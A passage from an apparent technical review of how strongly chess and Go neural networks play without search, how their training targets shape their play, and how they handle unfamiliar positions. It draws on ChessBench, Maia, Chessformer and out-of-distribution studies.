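The theorems can, however, support a prediction of failure. Suppose an observer knows an environment's true transition probabilities, applies the method to an agent, and gets an estimate whose error exceeds the bound for some n and δ. Then the agent must fall short of the success rate that n and δ describe on at least one goal of depth n. The observer can conclude this without having seen the agent fail, but cannot tell which goal it is.

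## How strongly chess and Go networks play with search switched off

The theoretical bounds start from a policy's regret on familiar positions, which researchers have to measure because no theorem gives it. They usually have the network play complete games without search against opponents of known strength, often including the same network with search. These games start from ordinary openings, so most of the positions resemble the training data, and a policy without search should perform close to its best.

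### Go in 2016 and 2017

The first strong evidence came from Go. As Dominik Klein recounts in *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), DeepMind tested the policy network of the original AlphaGo against Pachi, one of the strongest open-source Go programs of the time. Pachi used tree search, while the network played whichever move it rated most probable. The network won 85% of the games, a lead of about 300 Elo points.

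AlphaGo Zero, a later version, learned from self-play alone. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) gives its Elo rating as 5,185 with search and five seconds a move. The same network without search, again playing its most probable move, was rated 3,055. That is close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the search program that had beaten the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, so the raw network was already very strong by human standards. But its rating was 2,130 points lower than with search. By the Elo formula, it would win about five games in a million against the version with search, which in practice means almost never. That figure is inferred from results against players rated in between, and no match of practical length could confirm it.

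If a network played perfectly, search would have nothing to correct. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) therefore assesses a Go network without an opponent, by measuring how far tree search shifts the network's move probabilities. The shifts were smaller on average for the stronger network, but its largest ones were more extreme. An extreme shift occurs when the network puts nearly all its probability on a move that search then rejects. A rating averages over many games, so it would show the improvement but not the extreme cases.

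### Fifteen billion move values

The most thorough public test in chess is still that of Ruoss and colleagues, who released their data as ChessBench. They took 10 million games played on Lichess in February 2023, which contain about 530 million different positions. They then ran Stockfish 16 for 50 milliseconds per legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion move values and would have taken a single machine about 24 years.

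The largest network is a transformer, the design behind large language models, with 16 layers and 270 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It receives a position and one legal move, and outputs a probability for each of 128 equal intervals of win percentage. The policy ranks legal moves by their average win percentage under these probabilities. Training went through the data fewer than three times. Most positions in the test games were new to the network, as were nearly 99% of the starting positions in a separate set of puzzles, so it can't have played well by memorising answers.

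Ruoss and colleagues then ran a tournament of eleven players, in which every pair played 400 games from a variety of standard openings. The last column below gives the score that the Elo formula predicts for the 270-million-parameter network against each opponent.

| Player | Search | Rating | Expected score of the 270M network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270M network | no | 2299 | – |
| AlphaZero, policy output only | no | 1777 | 95% |
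| AlphaZero, value of each successor position | no | 1992 | 85% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | yes | 2470 | 27% |
| Leela, policy output only | no | 2292 | 51% |
| Leela, value of each successor position | no | 2418 | 34% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | yes | 2858 | 4% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms for each legal move | yes | 2711 | 8.5% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 s for each position | yes | 2935 | 2.5% |

The network is 412 Elo points behind the engine that labelled its data and would score about 8.5 points in 100 games against it. That engine was Stockfish playing below its usual strength, because it had to spend the same time on every legal move instead of dropping unpromising ones early. Without this restriction, and with about the same total time, Stockfish was 224 Elo points stronger.

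Ruoss and colleagues stress that comparisons between families of networks come with many caveats. For example, AlphaZero learned from 44 million games of self-play, and both it and Leela take the earlier moves of the game as input, which the 270M network doesn't. Comparing one network with and without search is cleaner. Leela's policy output alone is 566 Elo points below the same network with 400 simulations and would score about 3.7% against it. For AlphaZero the gap is 693 points, which corresponds to a score of about 1.8%.

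Scoring every position one move ahead closes part of that gap. Leela gains 126 points over its policy output this way, and AlphaZero gains 215. These gains are between a fifth and a third of what 400 simulations add. The scoring takes about thirty evaluations in a typical position, so the players marked "no" in the table use quite different amounts of computation.

The chess gaps aren't comparable with AlphaGo Zero's much larger gap of 2,130 points. Many games between strong chess programs end in draws, which pulls their ratings together, while draws are very rare in Go. AlphaGo Zero also used far more than 400 simulations a move.

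### One network, two ratings

The 270M network also played blitz on Lichess, where each side has only a few minutes for the whole game. It reached a rating of 2895 in 174 games against humans, but only 2299 in 228 games that were almost all against other programs. By the Elo formula, a player rated 596 points above an opponent should score 97% against them. Chance can't explain a gap this large, since it would shift a rating by less than about 100 points in samples of this size.

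Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations:

- Humans tend to resign lost positions. Programs play on, which gives the network time to spoil a win, as it sometimes does.
- Few humans on Lichess play against programs. The two groups therefore have almost separate rating scales, and nothing keeps the scales aligned.
- The network makes an occasional tactical mistake, and a program is more likely to punish it. A chess master who looked through some of the games had this impression.

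If only the second explanation were true, we could learn nothing about the network from the 596-point difference. The other two concern real weaknesses that show up against some opponents more than others. Rating Stockfish against humans only, at the settings used for the labels, would help to separate the explanations. If Stockfish also gained about 600 points, the scales would account for the difference. If it gained much less, the network's own mistakes would be the likelier cause. But Ruoss and colleagues rated only their largest network against humans, so there is no second player to compare.

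The network's tournament rating of 2299 doesn't independently confirm the lower figure, because the researchers fixed the tournament scale by assigning the network its Lichess rating against programs. The gap to Stockfish is better evidence. Stockfish, with the settings used to produce the labels, rated 2713 on Lichess, 414 points above the network, and the gap in the tournament was 412 points. But this comparison rests on only 30 games, and Leela with search rated 238 points lower on Lichess than in the tournament.

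The paper describes a rating of 2895 as grandmaster level, and its limitations section restricts that claim to human opponents. Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster". They note that online ratings run well above over-the-board tournament ratings for players of the same strength, and that nobody has tested any of these networks at classical time controls, where a human has hours to think. Apart from online blitz, the only recorded games against a human that they found are a five-game exhibition against a player rated 2100. Blitz also favours the network, which needs about 0.06 seconds per evaluation and never runs short of time. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the network beats very strong humans at online blitz.

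A forecast of the network's results should depend on whether it plays humans or programs, even though its training objective is the same. The network will probably beat a human rated 2500 on Lichess and lose to a program with the same rating.

### Newer networks and the remaining gap

Searchless networks have improved since, mostly through better design. The 270M network receives a position as a line of text, in which the two ends of a long diagonal are far apart. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, use one input for each of the 64 squares and let the network learn how each pair of squares is related, so it can connect squares a bishop's move apart as easily as neighbours. In small networks, this raised accuracy in predicting the search's move by 1.8 percentage points over the simplest alternative. They estimate that doubling the network's size would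 have added about 1.5 points.

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) go further and let the network adjust these relations to the position on the board. Their strongest network, Leela-CF, has 191 million parameters and learned from games that an earlier Leela network played using search. They also tested Leela-CNN, an older convolutional network of almost the same size, which builds up its representation of the board from neighbouring squares. Both papers set their rating scale by fixing the 270M network at its rating of 2299.

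| Network | Parameters | Policy output only | Value of each successor position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela-CNN (Monroe and colleagues) | 195 million | 2096 | 2168 |
| CF-240M (Monroe and Chalmers) | 243 million | 2347 | 2385 |
| Leela-CF (Monroe and colleagues) | 191 million | 2374 | 2466 |

Using only its policy output, Leela-CF rates 75 points above the 270M network and does less than a fiftieth of the arithmetic per move. The margin of error is about 37 points either way, so Leela-CF's lead over CF-240M in single-pass play could be due to chance.

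Miłosz and colleagues took the released network that matches Leela-CF and trained it further on its own games, played without search. The best version on their rating list gained 17 points, give or take 8, and scored 52% against the original in 1,000 games. Because they picked it from many versions, part of this small gain is probably luck. The further training lasted only 2,000 steps, and a longer run might achieve more.

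None of these tournaments included a player that used search, so the remaining gap has to be estimated by comparing ratings across tournaments. Ruoss and colleagues' 9-million- and 136-million-parameter networks also played in the *Chessformer* tournament, and their ratings there are within 20 points of their earlier ratings, which suggests that the two scales roughly agree. If so, Leela-CF's policy output is about 480 points below the older Leela with 400 simulations, with an expected score of about 6%, and its value output is about 390 points below, with an expected score of about 9%. In single-pass play, the gap to this opponent has shrunk from 566 points to about 480 in two years.

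Search players improve when their networks do, however. Monroe and colleagues replaced Leela-CNN with Leela-CF in the full Leela engine, which gained 105 to 112 rating points, depending on thinking time. Leela engines with networks of this type later beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments. Without search, the same change of network adds 278 points. A better network therefore seems to help more when no search is used to correct its mistakes, and so to narrow the gap between playing with and without search. Some of the narrowing may come from the rating scale, since about half the games between the two engines were draws.

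Ruoss and colleagues consider it unclear whether size alone could close the gap. In the first tournament, their 9-million-parameter network rated 2025, the 136-million one 2259 and the 270-million one 2299. That is about 60 points per doubling over the first interval and 40 over the second. If one of these rates held, a network would need roughly 30 billion to 300 billion parameters to gain the missing 412 points and match the engine that made its labels. This extrapolation rests on only three networks, and the rate may be falling. In a smaller experiment that held the number of parameters constant, adding layers stopped helping at about 16. Later progress has come from networks smaller than those of Ruoss and colleagues.

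### What a rating can show

A rating summarises results against the opponents a player has faced. Suppose a network is level with its opponents but always loses in one type of position, which comes up in one game in a thousand. This lowers its score by half a game point per thousand games and its rating by about a third of a rating point. The 270M network's tournament rating has a stated uncertainty of 15 rating points either way. To shift the rating that far, a weakness would have to turn about 4% of the network's games from even to lost.

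A rating also doesn't determine how one player will score against another. One of the versions that Miłosz and colleagues trained was rated half a point below the original network but scored 53% against it in 1,000 games. They also warn that ratings from a closed group can be too high for players that share the same blind spots, because no one in the group will exploit those blind spots.

Players with similar ratings can also differ in how well they solve tactical puzzles. Leela's policy output and the 270M network are 7 points apart in the tournament of Ruoss and colleagues, but they solve 88.6% and 95.4% of the puzzles, respectively. AlphaZero with search is rated 171 points above the 270M network but solves almost the same share of puzzles, 95.6%.

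A high rating is some evidence that a player is efficient relative to the opponents in its pool, meaning that they can't predict its mistakes, since they didn't find enough of them during the games to win. But someone who plays one blitz game has little chance to study a policy that repeats itself. Ruoss and colleagues had their network vary its first five moves to prevent easy exploits, and they can't rule out that a persistent opponent would find weaknesses, as researchers had already done with the Go program KataGo. In ordinary positions, the network isn't efficient relative to an opponent who uses Stockfish, because the engine can identify many of the network's mistakes and that opponent will usually win.

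Even Stockfish can misjudge a position. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela, in an apparently lost position, built a fortress, a defensive setup that the stronger side can't break. Without search, CF-240M put 93% of its probability on the only move that holds the draw and gave a draw a probability of 76%. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still evaluated its own side as winning by the equivalent of seven pawns. The game ended in a draw. Regret calculated from Stockfish's evaluation would have been small for every move, because Stockfish evaluated the position as lost whatever the defender played. A small regret is wrong for every move except the drawing one, since each of the others gives up half a point.

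### Positions with known answers

Chess programmers have worked backwards from checkmate to find the result of perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces. They store these results in tablebases, which can be used to look up the true value of a move. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016), a study of human players, defines an error as a move that worsens the result the player could have had with perfect play. If a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, the regret of a move is 0, ½ or 1, and calculating it doesn't require an engine's evaluation.

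*On the Road to Perfection* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2021) applied this test to Leela in three- and four-piece endgames. It counted the wrong decisions of an intermediate and a strong version, each with the policy network alone and with full tree search. Haque's 2021 thesis of the same title adds five-piece endgames. Even with so few pieces, Leela made several kinds of error. Unlike a rating, this count of mistakes doesn't depend on whether an opponent noticed them. Comparing play with and without search also separates the mistakes that search corrects from those that remain.

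Miłosz and colleagues tested the released Chessformer network on positions with a forced mate, using 20,000 positions for each mate length from one to four moves and 4,465 for mates in five. A position counted as solved only if every move the network chose kept the forced mate. The network solved 99.9% of the mates in one, 98.8% in two, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five.

The network solves fewer of the longer mates partly because they require more correct moves in a row. A mate in five turns into a mate in four after the right first move. If the resulting positions are as hard as those in the mate-in-four set, the network found the right first move in about 58.0/77.2 = 75% of the mates in five. The same calculation gives 83% for a mate in four, 94% for three and 99% for two. These are rough estimates because the sets contain different positions, but they suggest that each correct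 move is harder to find when the mate is further away.

However, these failures overstate the regret. A player who misses a mate in five often still has a winning position, so the regret is zero if only winning counts. The failures show how far ahead the network is reliable in sharp positions, but only an endgame test like Haque's shows how many of the misses lose half a point or more.

Go has solved positions too, mostly life-and-death problems, in which one player must save a group of stones and the other must capture it. In *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers*, Shih, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a program that proves its answers to solve 83 of 106 problems from a well-known collection by the grandmaster Cho Chikun. A small neural network guided the search, and the proofs show where the network was wrong. In one problem, it misjudged the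 first two moves of the solution but was right from the third onwards. In another, it gave the better of two moves a probability of 0.13 and the worse move 0.24, and the search spent about 300,000 steps on the worse move.

Whether the second case is an error depends on the objective. Both moves save the group, so neither has any regret under the rule of the problem. But the researchers had trained the network to prefer quick solutions, and it favoured the slower move, which is an error by that standard. The proofs also corrected the book on one problem, for which Cho gives a single answer and calls the first move difficult. The program found a second move that works, which a tester using the book as the answer key would have marked wrong.

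The endgame of king and rook against king shows most directly that a network can do well against one opponent and still be far from perfect play. The side with the rook can force mate in at most 16 moves. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes a network for this endgame that encodes hand-derived rules of thumb. The network checkmated one strong defender from 61.8% of the positions, but an exhaustive check of every possible defence showed that it could force mate from only 8.7%. In the other positions, at least one defence avoids mate, but the defender in the test did not always play it.

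A second version of the network replaces the rules of thumb with the exact distance to mate, calculated beforehand for all 175,168 positions, and it mates from every one of them. A network can therefore in principle play perfectly in a single pass, at least in an endgame small enough to solve completely in advance. Ruoss and colleagues' network had labels for about 530 million positions, a tiny fraction of those possible in chess, and has to evaluate the rest by their resemblance to these.

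## What happens when the training target changes and the game stays the same

Comparing networks trained on different objectives can show how much of their play the objective accounts for. A rating can't show this because it describes one network with one objective. If an observer can predict a policy from its objective, they should also be able to predict how the play will change when the objective changes. Chess allows many such comparisons because researchers have trained networks to estimate values, to copy an engine, to copy club players and to win without search, all under the same rules.

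### Move values, position values and best moves

Ruoss and colleagues trained three 9-million-parameter networks on positions from the same million human games. One learned Stockfish's value for every legal move, another learned its value for the position, and the third learned only the move it rated best. The third network was the weakest, which an observer would expect because its training loss penalizes a slight inaccuracy as much as a lost queen.

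| Training target | Puzzles solved | Agreement with Stockfish's best move | Rating, same games | Rating, same number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | 83.3% | 63.0% | +492 | +252 |
| Value of each position | 77.5% | 58.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Best move only | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0 | 0 |

Each rating column comes from its own tournament and puts the best-move network at zero.

Networks trained on move values do best in the first three columns of figures partly because a million games yield 1.6 billion move-value labels, but only about 55 million for each of the other targets. Ruoss and colleagues therefore trained all three kinds of network again on 40 million labels each. The move-value network no longer beat the position-value network, except at ranking the legal moves. The best-move network still trailed both by about 250 Elo points, which implies a score of just under 20%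 against either.

So predicting move values beat predicting position values mostly because it had more training data, but copying was weaker mainly for another reason. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that copying suffers because a best-move label omits everything Stockfish computed about the other moves, and that training on a full set of move probabilities would close most of the gap. They did not test this. Leela-CF, which was trained on the share of search visits each move received, does outplay their largest network in a single pass, but the two networks differ in many other ways.

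Other changes to the training show which parts of an objective matter. With the move-value labels held fixed, three different loss functions gave puzzle accuracies of 80.6%, 80.8% and 82.0%, differences that could be chance on a test of 1,000 puzzles. Giving Stockfish ten times longer to compute each label made no clear difference either. But accuracy fell from 83.3% to 49.9% when Ruoss and colleagues kept duplicate positions in the training data, instead of counting each position once as they normally did, and changed nothing else. Positions then appeared as often as they do in human games, where the same few openings recur. A training objective is an average over situations, and here the weights in that average affected accuracy more than the choice between training on values and training on best moves.

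A small test of legality gives the clearest example of behaviour that can be predicted from a network's loss but not from its purpose. The networks use a fixed list of 1,968 possible moves, most of them illegal in any given position. In normal play, the surrounding program offers only the legal ones. When Ruoss and colleagues removed this filter, the best-move network's first choice was legal in at least 99.5% of positions. The move-value network, although the stronger player, had a legal first choice in only 0.5% of positions from ordinary games and in none of a set of 1,000 opening positions. Stockfish gives no value for an illegal move, so training never adjusted the network's estimates for such moves. Some of these arbitrary estimates are very high, and the network chooses the move with the highest estimate.

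### Why a winning network may not finish the game

The labels also explain the won games that Ruoss and colleagues' networks failed to win, since every forced mate counts as 100%. The same problem can arise before there is a forced mate, because the highest of the 128 intervals of win percentage begins at 127/128, or about 99.2%. By the researchers' conversion formula,

win % = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368 · c)),

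where c is Stockfish's score in hundredths of a pawn, 99.2% corresponds to c ≈ 1,316. Any position that is better by more than about thirteen pawns therefore shares an interval with every forced mate.

In a game against a human rated 2145, the 9-million-parameter network could give check with a knight on h6 and mate in three, or give check on d6 and mate in five. It played the check on d6. Both moves have the label 100%, so the network's estimates for them differ only through small errors, say 99.7% and 99.6%, and the policy plays the move with the higher estimate. The errors change with the next position, and the network has no record of which mate its last move led to, so it may switch to a move that belongs to a different one. This can continue for many moves without bringing mate any closer.

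A longer game gives the network more chances to make a serious mistake. If the chance is 0.5% on each move (an invented figure), 60 unnecessary moves give it a 26% chance of making at least one. Unnecessary moves also risk a draw, because the rules end a game as a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

Someone who has read the labels would correctly expect the network to play purposefully until it is winning easily, and then to wander. Someone who reasons that the network "wants to win" would instead expect it to finish a won game, probably by the shorter mate. One possible remedy is to use labels that fall slightly with each extra move to mate, which should lead the network to prefer the shorter one. The network trained on exact distances to mate in king and rook against king did win from every position. Ruoss and colleagues noticed the wandering when their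 policies played real games, so this explanation came after the observation. Lost positions would provide a fresh test. If the labels give every forced loss the same value, the network should also fail to hold out for as long as it could.

### What no target could teach

The same networks have trouble with threefold repetition because their input lacks the game's history, not because of the training target. Two games can reach the same board, one for the first time and the other for the third. The inputs are identical, so the network must produce the same output for both, regardless of its size or training labels.

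Ruoss and colleagues work around this by setting a candidate move's value to 50% if it would complete a threefold repetition. This prevents the program from accidentally drawing with its own next move, but the network still can't detect that an opponent is about to force a draw. A proper solution would require adding the history to the input, but that alone wouldn't be enough, because the dataset keeps a single label for each board regardless of how the game reached it. The network that Miłosz and colleagues used does receive the last seven positions and markers for repetitions.

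The two defects can combine. A network that fails to make progress in a won position is more likely to repeat an earlier position, and it cannot detect the repetition.

The networks also play in ways that neither the labels nor the input obviously explain. Ruoss and colleagues asked players of national master strength and above to review the largest network's games. The players described an aggressive style, quite unlike Stockfish's even though every label came from Stockfish. The network sacrificed often and favored moves that set the opponent difficult problems, even when a calmer move was objectively better. One possible reason is that a policy that picks the highest of thirty imperfect estimates will tend to pick moves it overrates, and sacrifices are probably harder to evaluate than quiet moves. This explanation is a guess, and the masters' impressions are anecdotal, but the style would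 have been hard to forecast from the training objective.

### Trained to match people

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) made a larger change to the target. They took the network design of Leela, which normally learns from self-play, and trained it to predict the next move of human players on Lichess. They built nine networks, called Maia, one for each rating band from 1100 to 1900, and trained each on 12 million games. Leela reaches a rating of about 3000 after that many games of self-play, so a shortage of data can't explain why Maia plays so much worse.

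The researchers tested every network on about 500,000 positions from each band, leaving out the first five moves of each game and any move made in time trouble. If the target determines the play, each Maia should predict moves best in the band it learned from. The results nearly matched this, with each network's accuracy peaking between 50.8% and 52.9%, usually one band above its training band, and falling on both sides.

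Weakened versions of ordinary engines showed no such peak. Stockfish matched 33% to 41% of human moves, depending on its search depth, and every version matched strong players better than weak ones. The strongest version tested was therefore the best Stockfish predictor of 1100-rated players, even though its overall play is very different from theirs. The versions of Leela matched at most 46% of moves, and each was about equally accurate at all player levels. These results show that weakening an engine to a club player's level doesn't make it choose the moves a club player would.

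Adding search to Maia, even only ten steps, lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. This is also what one would expect from the target, since search moves a policy towards winning moves and Maia was trained to predict the move a person would play. Maia also predicted serious mistakes better than Leela did, though bad moves were harder for all the networks to predict.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg changed the training positions along with the target, since Maia learned from human games and Leela from its own. The comparison therefore can't separate the effects of the two. Even at its best, Maia fails to predict nearly half of human moves, partly because people with the same rating play different moves in the same position. Although they model players 800 rating points apart, the 1100 and 1900 versions of Maia choose the same move in 65% of positions, more often than either agrees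 with any version of Stockfish or Leela. CSSLab followed Maia with *Maia-2*, a single network that covers a range of ratings, and now recommends its successor, Maia-3.

### Outplaying the players it learned from

Maia plays better than a simple reading of its training target would predict. Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* warns that each version plays above the level it was trained on, and explains this by comparing Maia 1100 to a committee of 1100-rated players. The project's code page, *maia chess*, gives the same explanation.

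Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when this happens. Suppose k players produced the training data, each contributing equally in every position, and player i chooses move a in position s with probability f_i(a|s). With unlimited data, a network trained to predict the next move learns their average,

f̄(a|s) = (1/k) Σ f_i(a|s).

If the network draws its moves from these probabilities, its expected reward is the average of the players' expected rewards. An average can't exceed its largest member, so the network can earn a higher expected reward than the best player only if it departs from the probabilities it was trained to predict.

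The usual way to make the network play better than the players it learned from is to lower the sampling temperature τ. The program raises each move's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1 nothing changes, and as τ approaches 0 the program always plays the most probable move. Suppose four players each find the best move half the time, and otherwise each makes a favourite mistake that the others don't make. The network learns a probability of 0.5 for the best move and 0.125 for each of the four mistakes. At τ = 0.5 it plays the best move 80% of the time, and near τ = 0 it always does, although each player misses it half the time. As in a vote, the best move wins because the players share it but make different mistakes.

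A vote helps only if the players make different mistakes. If all four players take a poisoned pawn 60% of the time and find the best move 40% of the time, the network at low temperature takes the pawn every time and does worse in this position than any of its teachers. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states the general condition that low temperature removes errors as long as they are uncorrelated. A network can also beat its teachers by combining the skills of specialists. Zhang and colleagues prove this for players who play perfectly in their own part of the game and at random elsewhere, provided that the test covers more than one part.

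To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained 50-million-parameter networks on text transcripts of Lichess games, without showing them the board or the rules. They trained one network only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300, and a third on players up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two reached ratings of around 1500, but the third did not surpass the players in its training data.

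These ratings are indirect, because the networks played only Stockfish, which the researchers had rated through games against Maia. Comparing one network with itself at two temperatures avoids this problem. In 100 games by the network trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Estimated winning chances rose by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, with much larger gains in a few positions. This fits the theory, since weak players often play reasonable moves until one blunder decides the game, and a vote removes the blunder if it was one person's lapse.

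Zhang and colleagues attribute the third network's failure to a lack of diversity. In common positions, players rated up to 1500 choose from a narrower range of moves than those rated up to 1000, so there may be less individual error for a vote to remove. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on three datasets, and the measure of diversity leaves out most middlegame positions because they occur only once. The results would also look the same if networks of this size that learn from text can't play much better than 1500 for some other reason. Training the same network on much stronger players would help decide between these explanations.

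A policy's strength can't be predicted from the training objective alone, even when the objective determines the network's probabilities. Strength also depends on the rule that turns those probabilities into moves, which is often chosen after training. In Miłosz and colleagues' experiments, one frozen network gained 361 rating points when the program sharpened the network's probabilities in positions where the result was nearly settled, instead of sampling from them unchanged. Zhang and colleagues say that a vote can remove errors, but they see no evidence in it that a network will find solutions beyond those of any human expert.

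### Rewarded for winning without search

Training a network to copy a search is an indirect way to produce a player that won't use search. Miłosz and colleagues object to both the training target, which is the search's visit shares, and the training positions, which come from the search player's games. Their remedy is to have the network play itself without search and to reward it for winning.

Starting from the released Leela network, they ran 1,024 games at a time. The network draws each move from its own probabilities. The program then compares the network's evaluations before and after the move,

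A = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s),

where v is the expected score of the side to move, from 0 to 1, and s′ is the position after the move. If v was 0.55 before the move and the opponent's expected score afterwards is 0.35, then A = 0.65 − 0.55 = 0.10, and the update makes the move more likely. A negative A makes it less likely. Actual results enter when a game ends, and training carries them back to earlier positions through v.

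This update has a weakness. A move that the network stops playing can never earn a reward again, so an early preference can become permanent. Miłosz and colleagues therefore add a penalty,

β Σ π_base(a|s) · log [π_base(a|s) / π(a|s)],

where π_base is the original network, π is the one in training, and β sets the strength. If the original gave a move a probability of 0.2 and the new network gives it 0.1, that move adds 0.14 to the sum. If the new network gives it 0.002, the move adds 0.92. The penalty thus keeps alive the moves that the original network considered promising.

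Without any penalty, the network put 99.9% of its probability on a single sequence for the first two moves by each side. With the penalty, about 1,400 sequences covered 95% of the probability, compared with about 22,000 for the original network. Yet the versions with and without the penalty had ratings within about 17 points of each other. Two networks with the same reward and almost the same strength can therefore differ greatly in how predictable their individual moves are.

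When the networks always played their most probable move, the gain in strength was small but in the direction expected from the reward. The eight versions trained by self-play changed in rating by −6 to +17 points, and seven of them scored at least slightly above half against the original over 1,000 games.

If the networks instead draw their moves from their probabilities, as they did during training, the version that had gained 17 points is about 500 points stronger than the original and would score about 95% against it. Miłosz and colleagues treat this figure as a description of how concentrated the policies are rather than a gain in skill. It is still what the objective would lead us to expect, because training rewarded winning with sampled moves, and the surest way to win more of those games is to stop giving probability to bad moves. Most of that improvement doesn't show when a program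 plays only its top move.

The original training also limits what the new reward can do. Miłosz and colleagues looked at 6,840 puzzle positions in which the original network chose a wrong move. The version with the penalty and an adjustable temperature corrected 1,595 of them. In nearly all of those, the right move had already been among the original network's top few choices. It corrected none of the 390 positions in which the original network gave the right move a probability below 0.05. An observer who knew the new objective could have forecast most of the failures, but only with the original network's probabilities as well.

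Miłosz and colleagues' puzzle-trained network had the same starting point but a different training target. After equally long training, its accuracy on unseen puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, and on the hardest puzzles from 60% to 68%, about three times the largest gain from self-play. In complete games, however, it scored only 22% against the original network. Miłosz and colleagues attribute the loss to the training positions, which came from a fixed collection rather than the network's own games. Every puzzle contains a winning tactic or something close to it, so the network got no practice in positions with no such tactic, which make up most of a game.

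## Chess networks on positions unlike their training data

The puzzle-trained network had learned to play quiet positions before it trained on puzzles, so its losses don't show how a network handles a kind of position it has never seen. To find out, researchers have to remove one kind of position from the training data and then test the network on it, as Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) did in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. The frequency-ratio bound guarantees nothing for such positions, and only an experiment can show how well the network plays them.

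### Three queens and fifteen knights

Mészáros and colleagues trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to copy Stockfish's best move. They used the design of Ruoss and colleagues' largest network and the same positions from Lichess games, but first removed the boards that can arise only after a pawn promotes. On these boards, a player has more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or has two bishops on squares of the same colour. The removed boards made up 0.43% of the data, a little over two million boards. The remaining data still included promotions, because a player who loses the queen and then promotes a pawn to a queen has one queen again.

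The network gives a probability to each of 1,968 possible moves, and the researchers took the most probable one whether or not it was legal. They tested it on familiar puzzles, on familiar positions from games, and on six sets of positions with no counterpart in the training data:

- Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops.
- Positions from ordinary games with extra pieces.
- Positions from ordinary games with same-coloured bishops.
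- The 959 non-standard starting positions of Chess960, also called Fischer Random Chess. This popular variant shuffles the pieces behind the pawns but keeps the king between the rooks and the bishops on opposite colours.
- Other shuffled starting positions, which need not meet those two conditions.
- Artificial positions in which White has a king, two to four rooks and three to fifteen knights against a lone king.

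| Positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Familiar game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Unfamiliar puzzles | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starts | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Other shuffled starts | 97.0% | 22.8% | 84.6% |
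| Knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The last column leaves out positions with fewer than ten legal moves.

### Following the rules

A typical position has about thirty legal moves, so a random choice among the 1,968 possible moves would be legal about 1.5% of the time. The trained network made no illegal moves on the 2,000 familiar boards. On every unfamiliar set except the artificial one, at least 96% of its moves were legal. On the artificial set, 90% were.

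The network made four illegal moves in the unfamiliar puzzles, each time by moving a pinned piece, meaning one that would expose its own king to capture if it moved. In one case, Black's queen move would have been checkmate, but the queen was shielding its own king from White's queen. 342 of the puzzles contained a pin, so pins rarely led to illegal moves.

Mészáros and colleagues call this ability rule extrapolation and take it as evidence that the network has learned how each piece moves and can apply this on boards it has never seen. This is plausible because every one of the 525 million training labels is a legal move, so a knight moves the same way in every example, whatever else is on the board. A pin is harder to learn because it depends on the relative positions of at least three pieces. Early in training, the network learned to move only its own side's pieces. Its first choice then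 became reliably legal on familiar puzzles, and after that on unfamiliar ones.

A small rate of illegal moves adds up over a game. In tournament games, the network chose legal moves 99.92% of the time in standard chess, 99.36% in Chess960 and 95.96% in a variant called Horde. If the errors are independent, a network making 40 moves in a game has a 3% chance of choosing at least one illegal move in standard chess, 23% in Chess960 and 81% in Horde.

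The researchers suggest that extra pieces may explain the network's illegal moves in standard chess, because 0.29% of the boards it faced there were of the kind removed from training. But the network chooses an illegal move on only about 3% of such boards, so they would account for roughly a tenth of the errors. The rest probably came from familiar positions. The network made no illegal moves on 2,000 familiar boards, but that doesn't rule this out, because an error rate of 0.08% would produce fewer than two errors on average in a sample that size.

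### Why a mismatch may cost nothing

Agreement with Stockfish's first choice falls much further than the rate of legal moves, from 56.3% on familiar game positions to about 30% on boards with extra pieces and 23% on shuffled starts. Part of this drop may not reflect worse play, because many positions have several good moves and Stockfish ranks only one of them first.

Two versions of Stockfish often choose different moves. Mészáros and colleagues used Stockfish 17 as their reference, while the training labels came from Stockfish 16, run for less time. On 100 familiar game positions, Stockfish 17 picked the labelled move only 63 times. The network's 56.3% is not far below this agreement between the two versions, although a sample of 100 leaves a margin of about ten points either way. On the unfamiliar puzzles, however, Stockfish 17 found the listed solution 99.2% of the time.

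Lichess selects puzzles that have one clear answer. Any move other than the solution makes the player's position considerably worse, apart from alternative checkmates. This makes it easier for the network to match Stockfish, but it also makes a mismatch more harmful. If missing a puzzle lowers win probability by 40 points, and choosing a different opening move from Stockfish's lowers it by 2 points (both figures are invented), the network's average regret is 0.323 × 40 ≈ 13 points on the unfamiliar puzzles and 0.773 × 2 ≈ 1.5 points on the Chess960 starts, although it agrees with Stockfish three times as often on the puzzles.

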